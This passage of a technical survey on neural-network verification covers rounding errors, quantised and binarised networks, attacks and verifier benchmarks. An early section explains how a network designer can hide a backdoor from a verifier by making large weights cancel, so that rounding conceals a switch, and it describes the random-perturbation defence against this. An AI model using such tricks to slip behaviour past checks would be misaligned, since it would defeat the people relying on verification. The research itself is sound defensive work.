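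Jia and Rinard argue that proving robustness at 0.1 and claiming it only at 0.09999 does not reliably fix the problem, because nothing guarantees that the reduction is large enough. Someone who chooses the weights can enlarge the effect of rounding at will.

### Networks designed to mislead a verifier

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) studies a designer who submits a network for approval and wants the verifier to miss part of its behaviour. The paper's small test network contains very large numbers that cancel and leave a small one. The network adds them in an order that keeps the small number. MIPVerify passes the problem to a general-purpose solver, which rearranges the sum, and the small number is lost to rounding. The network and the solver both use float64, so the difference comes from the order alone.

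They tested 500 versions of this network at 17 magnitudes of the large numbers, with three different solvers. An adversarial example existed in every case, but all three solvers always reported that there was none.

They then used this construction as a hidden switch in the digit classifier that Tjeng and colleagues had verified to have an error rate of 4.38% at a radius of 0.1. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the altered network adds one to its answer, so a 3 becomes a 4. That pixel is black in every test digit, so the network's accuracy on the test set stays the same. An attacker can always turn the switch on within the radius, so the true error rate is 100%, but MIPVerify still reported 4.38%.

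Restricting the claim to stored images would not help here, because the radius allows changes of up to 25 levels and a stored value of 13 turns the switch on. The threshold, a brightness of 0.05, is 12.75 levels.

Their defence is to change every weight by a tiny random proportion, such as one part in a billion, before verifying. This left the ordinary network's accuracy at 98.11% and its verified error at 4.38%. In the altered network, the large numbers no longer cancel exactly. About half the time this turns the switch off permanently. Otherwise the switch still works, but the verifier can now detect it, and MIPVerify found the hidden behaviour for 98.3% of the test digits. A user can repeat the test with new random changes, or approve and deploy the changed network instead of the original. Zombori and colleagues propose this defence only against their own construction and expect that other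 numerical attacks are possible.

### Correct bounds on the exact network

A verifier can account for its own rounding errors with outward-rounded interval arithmetic. This works like the interval propagation of the previous section, except that the computer rounds the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up, so the exact result stays inside the interval. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ in float32, the addition gives the interval from 16,777,216 to 16,777,218. The subtraction then gives the interval from 0 to 2, which contains both the exact answer, 1, and the 0 that an ordinary float32 program computes.

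But if the verifier subtracts first and then adds the 1, no step needs rounding, and the interval contains only the number 1. This interval correctly bounds the exact result, but a network that adds from left to right still outputs 0, which is outside the interval.

Szász and colleagues proved that this can happen to interval analysis and its variants, which verifiers rely on for provable soundness. They call a verifier theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the exact output, and practically sound if it correctly bounds the output of the deployed network. To show that the difference matters, they built networks that behave differently depending on the precision or order of the operations. They could mislead every verifier they tested with such networks. Murray describes these networks as backdoors triggered by the machine they run on.

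The user often cannot control the order of the additions. There are three ways to add three numbers in pairs, 15 ways to add four, and more than 34 million ways to add ten, so a verifier cannot try every order for a sum with many terms. Zombori and colleagues point out that parallel hardware can use any of exponentially many orders, and that the order may change from run to run.

A classical result from numerical analysis covers every order at once. Let *u* be the largest relative error of one rounding, which is 2⁻²⁴ for float32. If a program multiplies *n* pairs of numbers and adds the products in any order, then, apart from a tiny extra term for numbers near the bottom of the format's range,

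|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ γₙ · (sum of the absolute values of the products), where γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1

For the three-number sum, γ₃ is about 3*u* and the absolute values add up to about 2²⁵, so the error is at most 6 and the computed result lies between −5 and 7. The only possible results are 0 and 1, so the bound is safe but wide. Large cancelling numbers are a problem because they increase the sum of absolute values, and therefore the bound, without changing the exact result.

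### Do conservative certificates absorb rounding?

MIPVerify is vulnerable to rounding errors because it certifies right up to the decision boundary. The Lipschitz check from the first section stops well short of the boundary, and that margin may be enough to cover the errors.

Murray tested this on a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that calculates in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network. The three networks were float32 classifiers for handwritten digits, pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST) and CIFAR-10 photographs. Their standard L2 radii are 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141 (about 76, 64 and 36 levels).

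One search allowed any float32 input. It used DeepFool to cross the decision boundary from a test image, then moved straight back towards the image to find points very close to the boundary. It produced false certificates for all three networks, and Murray stopped after 30 for each. The slack shrinks with the radius, so it does not make the certificates sound. The check allows the margin to fall by *L*·ε, which approaches zero as ε does, but rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

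The radii depended on the number format:

| Format | Radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|
| float16 | about 0.0004 to 0.009 |
| float32 | about 0.00000004 to 0.000002 |
| float64 | about 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The largest float32 radius is about 1/2000 of a level. A ball of that size contains at most one stored image, so these false certificates do not matter in practice for image files.

A second search covered only stored images, at the standard radii. For every test image that the certifier approved, a PGD attack searched the integer grid inside the ball for an image that the float32 network classified differently. It found none for any of the three networks. A certificate can fail this way only if the rounding errors at the two images together exceed the slack in the check, and in ordinary networks these errors are far too small. The attack could have missed such an image, but its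 result is consistent with the size of the errors.

Murray then changed the networks' weights to introduce large constants that cancel in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors in floating point. In the digit classifier, this made the difference between float32 and exact outputs about a million times larger, while accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier analyzes the exact network, where the constants cancel, so it still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test digits.

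This time the grid search succeeded at the standard radii:

| Altered network | Refuted certificates | Share of all certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 24 | 0.25% |
| Clothing | 204 | 2.5% |
| Photographs | 370 | 7.9% |

These counts are lower bounds, since the search may have missed some. In every case both the certified image and the misclassified one are ordinary 8-bit images.

Restricting a claim to stored images therefore does not make an exact-arithmetic proof valid for the running network. The restriction excludes counterexamples that no file can hold, including the ones Jia and Rinard found, but it does not affect the rounding inside the network, which can be large for a stored image too. Users also cannot assume that a network somebody else trained is unaltered. The certifier gave almost the same results for the original and altered networks because it never calculated the quantity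 that differed.

### Adding the rounding error to the margin test

The second section gave a rule for carrying a proof from one arithmetic to another: find a bound δ on how much the two margins can differ, and require a margin above δ. Murray calculates such a bound for fully connected ReLU networks and adds it to the Lipschitz check. The new test, which must hold for every competing class, is

float32 margin at the image − L·ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

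E₁ bounds the difference between the float32 margin and the exact margin at the original image. E₂ bounds the same difference at every input within distance ε. The test needs both because the Lipschitz constant *L* applies only to the exact network, so the argument has to move from float32 to exact arithmetic and back:

1. At the original image, the exact margin is at least the float32 margin minus E₁.
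2. Anywhere within distance ε, the exact margin is lower by at most *L*·ε.
3. At that point, the float32 margin is at least the exact margin minus E₂.

To find E₁ and E₂, the program follows two numbers through the layers. The number *r* is the greatest possible length of the exact vector entering a layer, and *D* is the greatest possible distance between that vector and the float32 one. Write ‖*W*‖ for the spectral norm of the weight matrix, the most it can lengthen any vector, and |*W*| for the same matrix with all minus signs removed. If a layer has *n* inputs and biases *b*, then the values for the next layer are

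κ = γₙ + u(1 + γₙ), which is about (n + 1)·u

r′ = ‖W‖·r + ‖b‖

D′ = (‖W‖ + κ·‖|W|‖)·D + κ·‖|W|‖·r + u·‖b‖

plus the same tiny term as before for very small numbers. The first part of *D*′ is the old error passing through the layer, and the rest is new error from the layer's own rounding. At the image, *r* starts as the length of the input vector and *D* as zero. For E₂, *r* starts ε higher. The last layer uses a similar formula for the difference between two scores. The program also checks at every layer that no number can exceed the largest value in the format, because the error bounds hold only if nothing overflows.

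On the two-pixel network, *D* is about 0.0000004 after the hidden layer, and E₁ and E₂ are each about 0.0000025. The sum of E₁ and E₂ is 0.05% of the margin of 0.01, so the certified radius hardly changes from 0.57 levels. In float16 each rounding error can be 8,192 times larger. E₁ and E₂ then add up to about 0.04, four times the margin, and the test cannot certify the image at any radius.

Because the worst-case bound grows from layer to layer, Murray also gives a tighter version for use before deployment. It runs the network once in float64 at the image and measures how far the float32 values are from the float64 ones. This measurement replaces most of the worst-case estimate in E₁, and the sizes of the measured values give a smaller *r* for E₂. The result is still a proof because the calculation also bounds the float64 run's own error.

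### What the corrected test costs

Murray measured the effect on six float32 networks. The table gives the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the certifier proves robust, and the time per input on a laptop. The last two rows cover handwritten characters sorted into 62 and 47 classes.

| Task | Exact arithmetic only | float32 test | float32 test with measurements | Time without and with measurements |
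|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 2.0 and 5.3 ms |
| Clothing | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 3.8 and 9.0 ms |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 5.7 and 14.3 ms |
| Particle physics data | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% | 4.1 and 13.9 ms |
| Characters, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% | 3.5 and 8.0 ms |
| Characters, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% | 7.7 and 16.4 ms |

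The loss is small except on the photographs, where the plain test loses more than half of its certificates. The rounding bound grows with the norm of the input vector, which is larger for the photographs partly because they have 3,072 values against 784 for a character. The norm is about 207 times the radius to be certified for the photographs, compared with 35 times for the characters. Network size does not explain the loss, since the network for 62 character classes has the same architecture as the one for photographs and loses less than one percentage point.

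The test rejected every false certificate from the searches described above, in all three number formats. On the three altered networks, it certified nothing at the standard radii, because it can't distinguish certificates that would have been true from false ones and so rejects the whole network.

The test also depends on the certifier's own arithmetic being correct, and ensuring that used to be the slow part. Tobler and colleagues calculated the spectral norms in exact fractions, which took tens of hours for the photograph network. Murray does most of this work in float64 and adds a bound on the rounding error at each step. This took 19.5 seconds and matched the exact calculation almost perfectly.

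Both use Gram iteration to bound a matrix's spectral norm. The square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries is an upper bound, but it can be much larger than the norm. Multiplying the matrix by its own transpose squares the spectral norm, so the square root of the same bound on the product is also an upper bound, and repeating this process tightens it. For the hidden layer of the two-pixel network, the bound is 2.646 at first, 2.360 after one round and 2.306 after two, while the true norm is 2.303. The networks above needed about a dozen rounds.

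The bound assumes that every operation rounds to the nearest floating-point number in the standard way. Murray gives adjusted formulas for software that replaces extremely small numbers with zero. The theory does not cover special hardware that fuses several operations into one, or activation functions that need rounding themselves, such as the sigmoid. The proofs of the theorems are machine-checked, but the certifier is an ordinary Python program.

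### Charging for every operation

ERAN, a verifier that includes DeepPoly, tracks linear bounds for every unit and widens them to cover the rounding error in each product. DeepPoly's bounds are often tighter than those from a single Lipschitz constant, but the widening accumulates with the network's depth and width.

Murray compared the two on the five image networks. DeepPoly works with L-infinity boxes, so each one had to prove a box that fits inside the L2 ball, which is an easier claim. The "adjusted" column is a modified version that undercounts float32 rounding and so flatters the tool. All figures are again shares of test images that are correct and certified:

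| Task | DeepPoly, exact arithmetic | DeepPoly, float32, adjusted | DeepPoly, float32, as published | Murray's test with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 97.09% | 96.73% | 90.46% | 95.31% |
| Clothing | 49.43% | 17.49% | 0.02% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 41.26% | 3.00% | 0.02% | 27.52% |
| Characters, 62 classes | 74.46% | 52.13% | 0.00% | 75.01% |
| Characters, 47 classes | 54.54% | 0.69% | 0.00% | 70.06% |

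The adjusted version needed 92 to 547 milliseconds per image on a data-centre GPU. The results favour Murray's test in one respect, because the networks had been trained to do well under Lipschitz certification. The comparison between DeepPoly's own columns does not depend on that advantage, and it shows how many certificates a verifier can lose by accounting for rounding error in every operation. Neither tool lost any certificates for networks that run in float64, and neither could certify anything in float16.

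Solver-based verifiers have fewer ways to handle rounding error. Jia and Rinard discuss solvers that calculate in exact fractions, but these would be slow, and their results would apply only to networks that also run in exact arithmetic, which no deep learning library they knew of supported. A solver that rounds outwards is more practical, but its proof covers only one way of running the network, and switching to Winograd convolution could invalidate it. FMIPVerify extends the integer program to floating point, but it has handled only images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels and networks about a tenth the size of Murray's.

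Most verifiers assume real arithmetic both for the network and for their own calculations. Murray lists several, including alpha-beta-CROWN. PyRAT uses rounded intervals to protect its own calculations from rounding error. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, also see a significant gap between the soundness of current methods in theory and their implementation. Rounding has also inflated the radii certified by randomized smoothing, a statistical method covered in a later section.

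### Verifying the program itself

The most direct remedy is to verify the code that will run. If the network is a C program, the code specifies the number format and the order of operations, and general-purpose tools can prove properties of C programs. Many of these tools turn the program into a logical formula about individual bits and pass it to a solver.

Manino and colleagues built a test set for this purpose, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, and released it in October 2025. It contains 912 small C programs, each with a claim to prove or refute. Of these claims, 450 are true and 462 are false. The programs range from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. To know the right answers in advance, the researchers checked functions of one variable on every float32 input, and designed many of the networks so that the answer follows from how they were built.

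For two groups of networks, they relied on answers from exact-arithmetic verifiers in a past VNN-COMP. They reran the counterexamples in C to see which still worked, and removed two of the 208 false claims because they had no working counterexample. This check could not be used on claims that the competition tools had proved, so those labels remain uncertain.

They ran eight software verifiers with a limit of 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program:

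| Tool | Correct answers | False alarms | False proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

On average a tool gave the right answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. The rest ended in a timeout, a memory failure or no verdict. PeSCo's ten false proofs are the most serious errors, since a user would take them as guarantees. (The researchers also develop ESBMC, but they ran its published version unchanged.)

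The tools did best on single layers with 2 to 10 inputs, where they averaged 42% correct. For whole networks, the average fell below 10%. ESBMC settled 16 of 108 questions about networks designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, and ten of those concerned the smallest networks, with four units per layer. CBMC settled 80 of the 331 programs from the competition, whose networks have 64 to 512 units, and no other tool settled any. By contrast, some of the exact-arithmetic verifiers in the previous section handle networks with millions of parameters.

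The C language does not specify exactly how to round the results of functions such as the exponential, so a verifier has to assume some behaviour or treat the function as unknown. Manino and colleagues added complete source code for these functions to the 180 programs that use them. With one of the two libraries they tried, this eliminated almost all of the wrong answers from CBMC and Pinaka while preserving nearly all the right ones. ESBMC did slightly worse because it had more code to analyse, while CPAChecker and PeSCo gave more answers, most of them wrong.

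The tools have improved unevenly. Older versions of ESBMC gave up to 295 wrong answers on these programs because of a bug in an unrelated part of the tool. An early version of the test set exposed the bug. The 2024 version gave 162 right answers and no wrong ones, the 2025 version 231 right and ten wrong, and the 2026 version 114 right and none wrong.

A proof about a C program applies to that program only if the compiler preserves its arithmetic, and it doesn't cover the same weights run in PyTorch on a GPU. Such proofs suit small networks on microcontrollers, which often run as plain C. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps, so that every implementation can compute the same result.

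## Testing and verifying quantised networks

Jia and Rinard propose keeping weights and activations at multiples of fixed steps, which is close to what a quantised network already does. Henzinger and colleagues cite Tesla's Autopilot hardware, which runs 8-bit networks, as an example. Integer arithmetic removes most of the problems described in the previous section, because integers add up to the same total in any order. A verifier can therefore model the network exactly as it runs, but that model is hard to search.

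### One neuron in integers

Uniform quantisation stores a real number *r* as an integer *q*:

q = clamp(round(r/s + z))

The scale *s* is the size of one step, and the zero point *z* is the integer that stands for 0. The clamp replaces an integer outside the format's range with the nearest one inside it. Unsigned 8-bit integers run from 0 to 255 and signed ones from −128 to 127. The program recovers an approximate real number by computing *s*·(*q* − *z*). *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes the scheme in PyTorch, which fixes all scales and zero points before the network runs.

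A neuron with integer inputs *x*, weights *w* and bias *b* then computes

y = clamp(round(z_y + M · (Σ (w − z_w)(x − z_x) + b))), where M = s_w · s_x / s_y

Each product has the scale *s_w*·*s_x*. The bias uses the same fine scale, so rounding it introduces very little error. Multiplying the total by *M* converts it to the scale of the output. If the zero point of the output is 0, clamping at 0 implements ReLU.

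Unit 1 of the two-pixel network computes *v*₁ + *v*₂ − 0.5. The stored pixels, 51 and 204, are already integers with a scale of 1/255. In this example, the weights have a scale of 1/32, the hidden units have a scale of 1/120, and all zero points are 0.

1. Each weight of 1 becomes 32, and the bias becomes −0.5 · 32 · 255 = −4,080.
2. The total is 32·51 + 32·204 − 4,080 = 4,080.
3. *M* is 120/(32·255) = 1/68, and 4,080/68 = 60.
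4. The unit stores 60, which stands for 60/120 = 0.5, the exact answer.

If both pixels drop by one level, the total is 4,016, and 4,016/68 is 59.06. The unit stores 59, which stands for 0.4917, while the exact value is 0.4922. Unit 2's total is negative for both images, so it stores 0.

Now give the output layer a scale of 1/60 and a zero point of 66, which leaves room for negative scores. Near the original image, the result depends only on the sum of the two pixels:

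| Sum of the pixels | Exact network | Unit 1 stores | Scores of A and B | Quantised network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 254 or 255 | A | 60 | 126 and 125 | A |
| 253 | A | 59 | 125 and 125 | tie |
| 252 | B | 59 | 125 and 125 | tie |
| 250 or 251 | B | 58 | 124 and 124 | tie |
| 249 | B | 57 | 123 and 124 | B |

Ties are common with so few possible scores, so a claim has to state how the network breaks them. *QVIP* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) defines the answer as the first class with the highest score, so a tie between A and B here gives A. Under that rule, an attacker must lower both pixels by three levels to change the quantised network's answer, although two levels are enough against the original network. If the program listed B first, one level would be enough against the quantised network.

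The claim also has to include the rounding rule. The PyTorch scheme rounds to the nearest integer, Henzinger and colleagues round down, and Giacobbe and colleagues round towards zero before adding the bias. For pixels 50 and 204, the total divided by 68 is 59.53. Rounding to the nearest integer gives 60, so A wins, but rounding down gives 59, which is a tie.

### From rounding error to search

An integer neuron rounds only once, at the end, as long as the sum doesn't overflow, whereas a floating-point network rounds at almost every addition. Henzinger and colleagues calculate that a sum of *n* products of *k*-bit numbers needs at most 2*k* + log₂*n* + 1 bits. That is 27 bits for 784 pixels and 8-bit numbers, and hardware usually provides 32. The main detail left to check is how the device multiplies by *M*, which is rarely a simple fraction.

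The verifier no longer has to bound an error, but it must account for every jump in value that rounding creates. Suppose each pixel of the two-pixel image can change by one level. Unit 1 can then store 59, 60 or 61, and unit 2 always stores 0. Class A scores at least 125 and class B at most 126, so separate bounds on the scores do not prove robustness. Trying all three values of unit 1 proves it if ties go to A, because the scores (A, B) are (125, 125), (126, 125) and (127, 126). But an 8-bit unit can take 256 values, so a layer of 100 such units has about 10²⁴¹ combinations, which is too many to try.

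### Attacking through a staircase

Rounding also disables gradient attacks, because a tiny change to the input almost never changes a rounded value, and so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. On the two-pixel image, the fast gradient sign method multiplies the radius by the sign of the gradient, which is zero, and returns the original image. A tester who counts only successful attacks would record the image as robust at every radius.

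The usual remedy is a straight-through gradient, which treats rounding as if it changed nothing. Huang and colleagues replace each rounding step in a copy of the network with

y = round(x) + x − detach(x)

where detach(*x*) has the value of *x* but counts as a constant when the software computes gradients. The last two terms cancel, so *y* equals the rounded value, but its gradient is that of *x*. Simply deleting the rounding steps would work less well, because the gradient of a later layer depends on the values that reach it, and the errors would build up from layer to layer. On the two-pixel image, the straight-through gradient points in the right direction for both pixels. With a radius of three levels, one step gives 48 and 201, and the quantised network answers B.

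Alternatively, the attacker can compute adversarial examples on the original network and submit them to the quantised one. This needs no special gradient, but an example that fools the original network may not fool the quantised one. For instance, the stored image with pixels 50 and 202 fools the original two-pixel network but only produces a tie in the quantised one. The attacker can also use a method that needs no gradient, such as the Boundary Attack, which starts from a random image that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original image, keeping only steps after which the answer is still wrong.

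When an attack on a quantised network fails, the tester can check how many images have a gradient of exactly zero, and can raise the radius to 255 levels. At that radius the attack is allowed to change the input into any other image, so an attack that still fails is broken.

### Does quantisation make a network resilient?

*On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024) concludes that quantised networks have some resistance to adversarial attacks, because the attacks needed larger changes to the images. The study trained a small digit classifier and ResNet20, a network for CIFAR-10 photographs, at six bit widths from 1 to 16, leaving the first and last layers unquantised. It then ran five untargeted attacks directly on each version. Some attacks still succeeded at a high rate.

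Limitations of the attacks probably explain part of that resistance. The study describes earlier experiments in which quantised activations masked the gradients that FGSM, BIM and ZOO rely on, while C&W and another attack suited to noisy functions still worked. Quantising only the weights, which does not create a staircase function, did not protect the network. The study reports similar observations, and the researchers had previously found C&W and the Boundary Attack very effective even at low bit widths.

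The larger changes are also weak evidence because their size depends partly on the attack. The Boundary Attack ends farther from the original image when the tester allows fewer steps. Only a verifier can prove that a quantised network is harder to fool.

Exact verifiers have given a less favourable picture on small networks:

- Giacobbe and colleagues found that a gradient attack designed for quantised networks often missed adversarial examples, and that its false conclusions became more frequent as the number of bits fell. Their networks also needed more bits to be acceptably robust than their accuracy suggested.
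- Zhang and colleagues trained digit classifiers at 4 to 10 bits. Accuracy stayed about the same, but robustness improved greatly with more bits.
- Huang and colleagues found that the original networks resisted attack better at small radii and the quantised ones at large radii. However, they counted unresolved images as resisting, and the verifier left more images unresolved on the quantised networks.

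These verifiers cannot be used to refute the claim for a network like ResNet20, which they cannot handle. The attack results do not establish the claim, so a tester should not count quantisation as a defence.

### Bit-vector formulas

Some SMT solvers can search for solutions to formulas about bit-vectors, which are integers of a fixed width, with operations such as addition and shifting. Giacobbe and colleagues used one of these, Boolector, to build the first complete verifier for networks quantised to several bits. Their formula describes each neuron in three steps:

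- total = the sum of the weights times the inputs
- shifted = bias + the total shifted right by *F* bits
- output = 0 if the shifted value is negative, the cap if it is above the cap, and otherwise the shifted value

Shifting right by *F* bits divides by 2^*F*, so *M* is a power of two here. The verifier adds the input condition and the negation of the claim to the formula, then runs the solver to search for a solution. Any solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, the claim holds. The method is sound and complete because the formula matches the integer calculation bit for bit.

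The study's main improvement was to reorder the additions. Written as a chain, a sum of 784 terms is 783 additions deep, but adding the terms in pairs, then adding the pairs, and so on takes only 10 levels. Both orders give the same integer, so the verifier can use whichever one the solver handles faster. The study tested a digit classifier at 6 to 10 bits. Its 890 neurons include the 784 input pixels, so only 106 calculate anything. When the terms were added in pairs, the solver found every attack within 16 hours, with a median of 3 hours and 41 minutes, but with the chain it ran out of time on every question above 6 bits.

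The same kind of formula can describe other properties. Giacobbe and colleagues also searched for the largest difference in the mathematics grades a network predicts for two students who differ only in gender. They found a substantial gap, which grew as the number of bits fell.

Henzinger and colleagues made the formulas smaller. They use interval propagation to find the range of each neuron and then apply three simplifications:

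- They remove cases that cannot occur. In the two-pixel example at a radius of one level, unit 1 stays between 59 and 61, so neither clamp limit matters, and unit 2 is always 0.
- They give each number only as many bits as its range needs.
- They reuse multiplications. If a formula already contains 3*x*, it can get 6*x* by shifting 3*x* left by one bit.

They tested these on 6-bit networks with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, for digits and for pictures of clothing. The table shows the share of questions that each encoding settled, using the same underlying solver:

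| Radius, in input steps | Digits, earlier encoding | Digits, simplified | Clothing, earlier encoding | Clothing, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% | 100% | 50.6% | 87.4% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 94.9% | 7.8% | 81.1% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 74.0% | 2.3% | 62.8% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 55.7% | 0% | 40.9% |

The median time for a digit question fell from 2,798 seconds to 5. Nearly all of the gain came from removing impossible cases. With all three simplifications, the method settled 318 of the 391 digit questions. It settled only 88 without the removal of impossible cases, and 315 or 316 without one of the other two simplifications.

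### Integer constraints

An integer program can express the same calculation if it has a way to describe rounding. For unit 1, write *t* for the total before division and *y* for the stored value. Rounding to the nearest integer becomes two linear constraints on the whole number *y*:

y − t/68 ≤ 0.5 and t/68 − y ≤ 0.5 − e

The small constant *e* prevents two values of *y* from both satisfying the constraints when *t*/68 is exactly halfway between two whole numbers. Because *t* is a whole number, any *e* up to 1/68 is safe. With *t* = 4,016, the constraints leave only *y* = 59. The program uses 0-or-1 variables to express the maximum or minimum that each clamp limit needs, as Tjeng and colleagues did for ReLU.

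In 2022, Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, treated rounding down in a similar way. To divide 55 by 4 and round down, they require a whole number *y* to be at most 13.75 and at least 13.75 minus an offset. An offset of 0.75 leaves only *y* = 13. An offset of 0.5 would leave no whole number, so the solver would find no counterexample even if one existed, and the result would look like a proof. For 8-bit networks they recommend an offset of 1 − 2⁻¹⁶, which is large enough for every division in the network.

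QVIP instead gives each possible output value of a neuron its own 0-or-1 variable, and the constraints select the variable whose step contains the neuron's total. Zhang and colleagues also use interval propagation to remove steps that a neuron cannot reach. On one 6-bit digit classifier, this removed 85% of the variables at a radius of 1 and 22% at a radius of 30.

All of these encodings are sound and complete in theory, but they rely on Gurobi, a solver that calculates in float64 and tolerates tiny violations of its constraints. The previous section described how errors in such solvers led to false proofs. A bit-vector solver avoids this weakness because it works on the integers directly.

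Integer programs were much faster than the formulas of Henzinger and colleagues in most tests. This is the share of questions that each method settled within two hours, on a 6-bit digit classifier with 100 hidden units:

| Radius, in input steps | Bit-vector formulas | QVIP, one thread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.7% | 100% |
| 2 | 22% | 97% |
| 3 | 4.2% | 94.8% |
| 4 | 0% | 80.8% |

On a classifier with 64 hidden units, the bit-vector method took a total of 3,388 seconds on the questions it solved at a radius of 2. QVIP took 1.6 seconds on the same questions. One question remained unsolved by both tools after 24 hours.

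QVIP can also find the largest robust radius of an image. It raises the radius until a proof fails, then repeatedly halves the interval between the last success and the first failure. Because inputs are integers, the search ends with the exact radius.

Mistry and colleagues verified 8-bit digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 256 units. Across four digit networks, their integer program settled 290 of 315 verification questions on one thread and all 315 on eight threads. An earlier bit-vector encoding by Baranowski and colleagues settled none of them. The integer program also settled each of 800 questions like those of Henzinger and colleagues within three minutes, while the simplified bit-vector method ran out of time on 288. Median times were about equal, so the integer program's advantage was on the hard questions.

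These networks were somewhat easier to verify than their size suggests. One of the two large networks took its inputs in steps of 1/32, which left only 33 shades from black to white. The radius of 0.05 covered 1.6 of these steps, compared with 12.75 levels in an 8-bit image. The integer program also did worse on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, where it ran out of time on 20 of 180 questions even with eight threads, while the bit-vector encoding ran out on 5.

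### Combining attacks, bounds and exact search

Huang and colleagues' tool, EQV, searches for counterexamples with a straight-through gradient attack and for a quick proof with linear bound propagation. It uses an integer program to decide the cases that neither method settles, and uses the bounds to simplify the program's constraints. It rewrites each clamp as two ReLUs so that it can reuse existing methods for ReLU. EQV models PyTorch's default quantisation exactly, whereas QVIP supports only a simpler scheme.

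QVIP and EQV each had up to 300 seconds per digit to check 100 digits on a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. At a radius of 4, QVIP took 11,751 seconds in total and ran out of time on 30 digits, while EQV settled every digit in a total of 104 seconds. The comparison is only rough because the two networks had the same shape but different weights and quantisation.

The results for larger networks show where the limit lies. With 30 minutes per digit, EQV reached these outcomes:

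| Radius, in input steps | Two layers of 100: proved, refuted, undecided | Two layers of 512: proved, refuted, undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95%, 2%, 3% | 88%, 1%, 11% |
| 8 | 79%, 5%, 16% | 16%, 2%, 82% |
| 12 | 36%, 27%, 37% | 1%, 7%, 92% |
| 16 | 7%, 59%, 34% | 0%, 22%, 78% |

Bound propagation often proves robustness at small radii, and the gradient attack often finds counterexamples at large radii. The hardest cases lie close to the largest radius at which the image is robust, where a proof has little slack and counterexamples are rare. Running the integer program and bound propagation on 20 threads improved efficiency by less than 10%.

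The largest multi-bit network in these studies, the latest of which dates from 2023, has two layers of 512 units and about 670,000 parameters. The real-arithmetic verifiers in the 2026 competition handled networks several times larger.

### Binarised networks and counting

A binarised network stores its weights and activations as −1 or 1. A product is then 1 when an input matches its weight and −1 when it does not, so the sum over *n* inputs is twice the number of matches minus *n*. The unit outputs 1 if this sum plus the bias *b* is at least zero, which means

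number of matches ≥ (n − b)/2

With three inputs and a bias of −1, for example, the unit outputs 1 when at least two inputs match. Each unit is therefore a logical condition that at least *k* of *n* statements are true. In 2018, Narodytska and colleagues used this to translate a whole binarised network into a logical formula for a SAT solver, which searches for true-or-false values that satisfy the formula. The method is sound and complete, and Henzinger and colleagues credit it with handling networks of decent size, but it does not extend to networks with more bits.

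A SAT solver reports whether a failing input exists. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks*, count the failing inputs instead, using binary decision diagrams. Such a diagram is a branching set of questions about one variable at a time, in which identical branches share their continuation. The condition "at least two of three" needs only four questions, and a program can count its solutions from the end backwards:

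1. Ask about the third variable only when exactly one of the first two is true. One of its two values leads to success.
2. If the first variable is false, the second must be true, and then step 1 applies. That gives 1 solution.
3. If the first variable is true, a true second variable succeeds whatever the third is, which gives 2 solutions. A false one leads to step 1, which gives 1 more.
4. The total is 1 + 3 = 4 solutions out of 8 inputs.

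The size of the diagram for "at least *k* of *n*" grows roughly as (*n* − *k*)·*k*, although there are 2ⁿ inputs. The tool BNNQuanalyst builds diagrams for the units, combines them layer by layer within the chosen set of inputs, and counts how many inputs the network assigns to each class.

Counting with a diagram is useful when there are too many inputs to test one by one. An image of a digit with 784 black-or-white pixels has 15.7 billion versions in which at most four pixels differ, and testing them all at 10,000 images a second would take 18 days.

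BNNQuanalyst handled networks with 784 inputs, 200 hidden units and four internal blocks. An earlier method that also built exact diagrams was limited to about 64 inputs and five hidden units. BNNQuanalyst was hundreds of times faster on average than a tool that estimates the count with a SAT solver, and its counts are exact.

The count gives the chance of failure only if every input in the set is equally likely. That assumption may be reasonable for random noise, but an attacker needs just one failing input, so a network that fails on three of 15 billion images is still not robust.

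Work from 2026 looks for faster ways to search. *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) recasts verification as minimising a quadratic function of 0-or-1 variables, a form that quantum annealers and similar machines accept. The experiments used simulated annealing and another heuristic solver on a ten-class digit classifier. These solvers may miss the lowest value, so they can find a counterexample but cannot prove that none exists. *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) proposes specialised hardware for this kind of problem.

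Larger binarised networks remain out of reach, as the traffic sign networks in the 2026 competition showed.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

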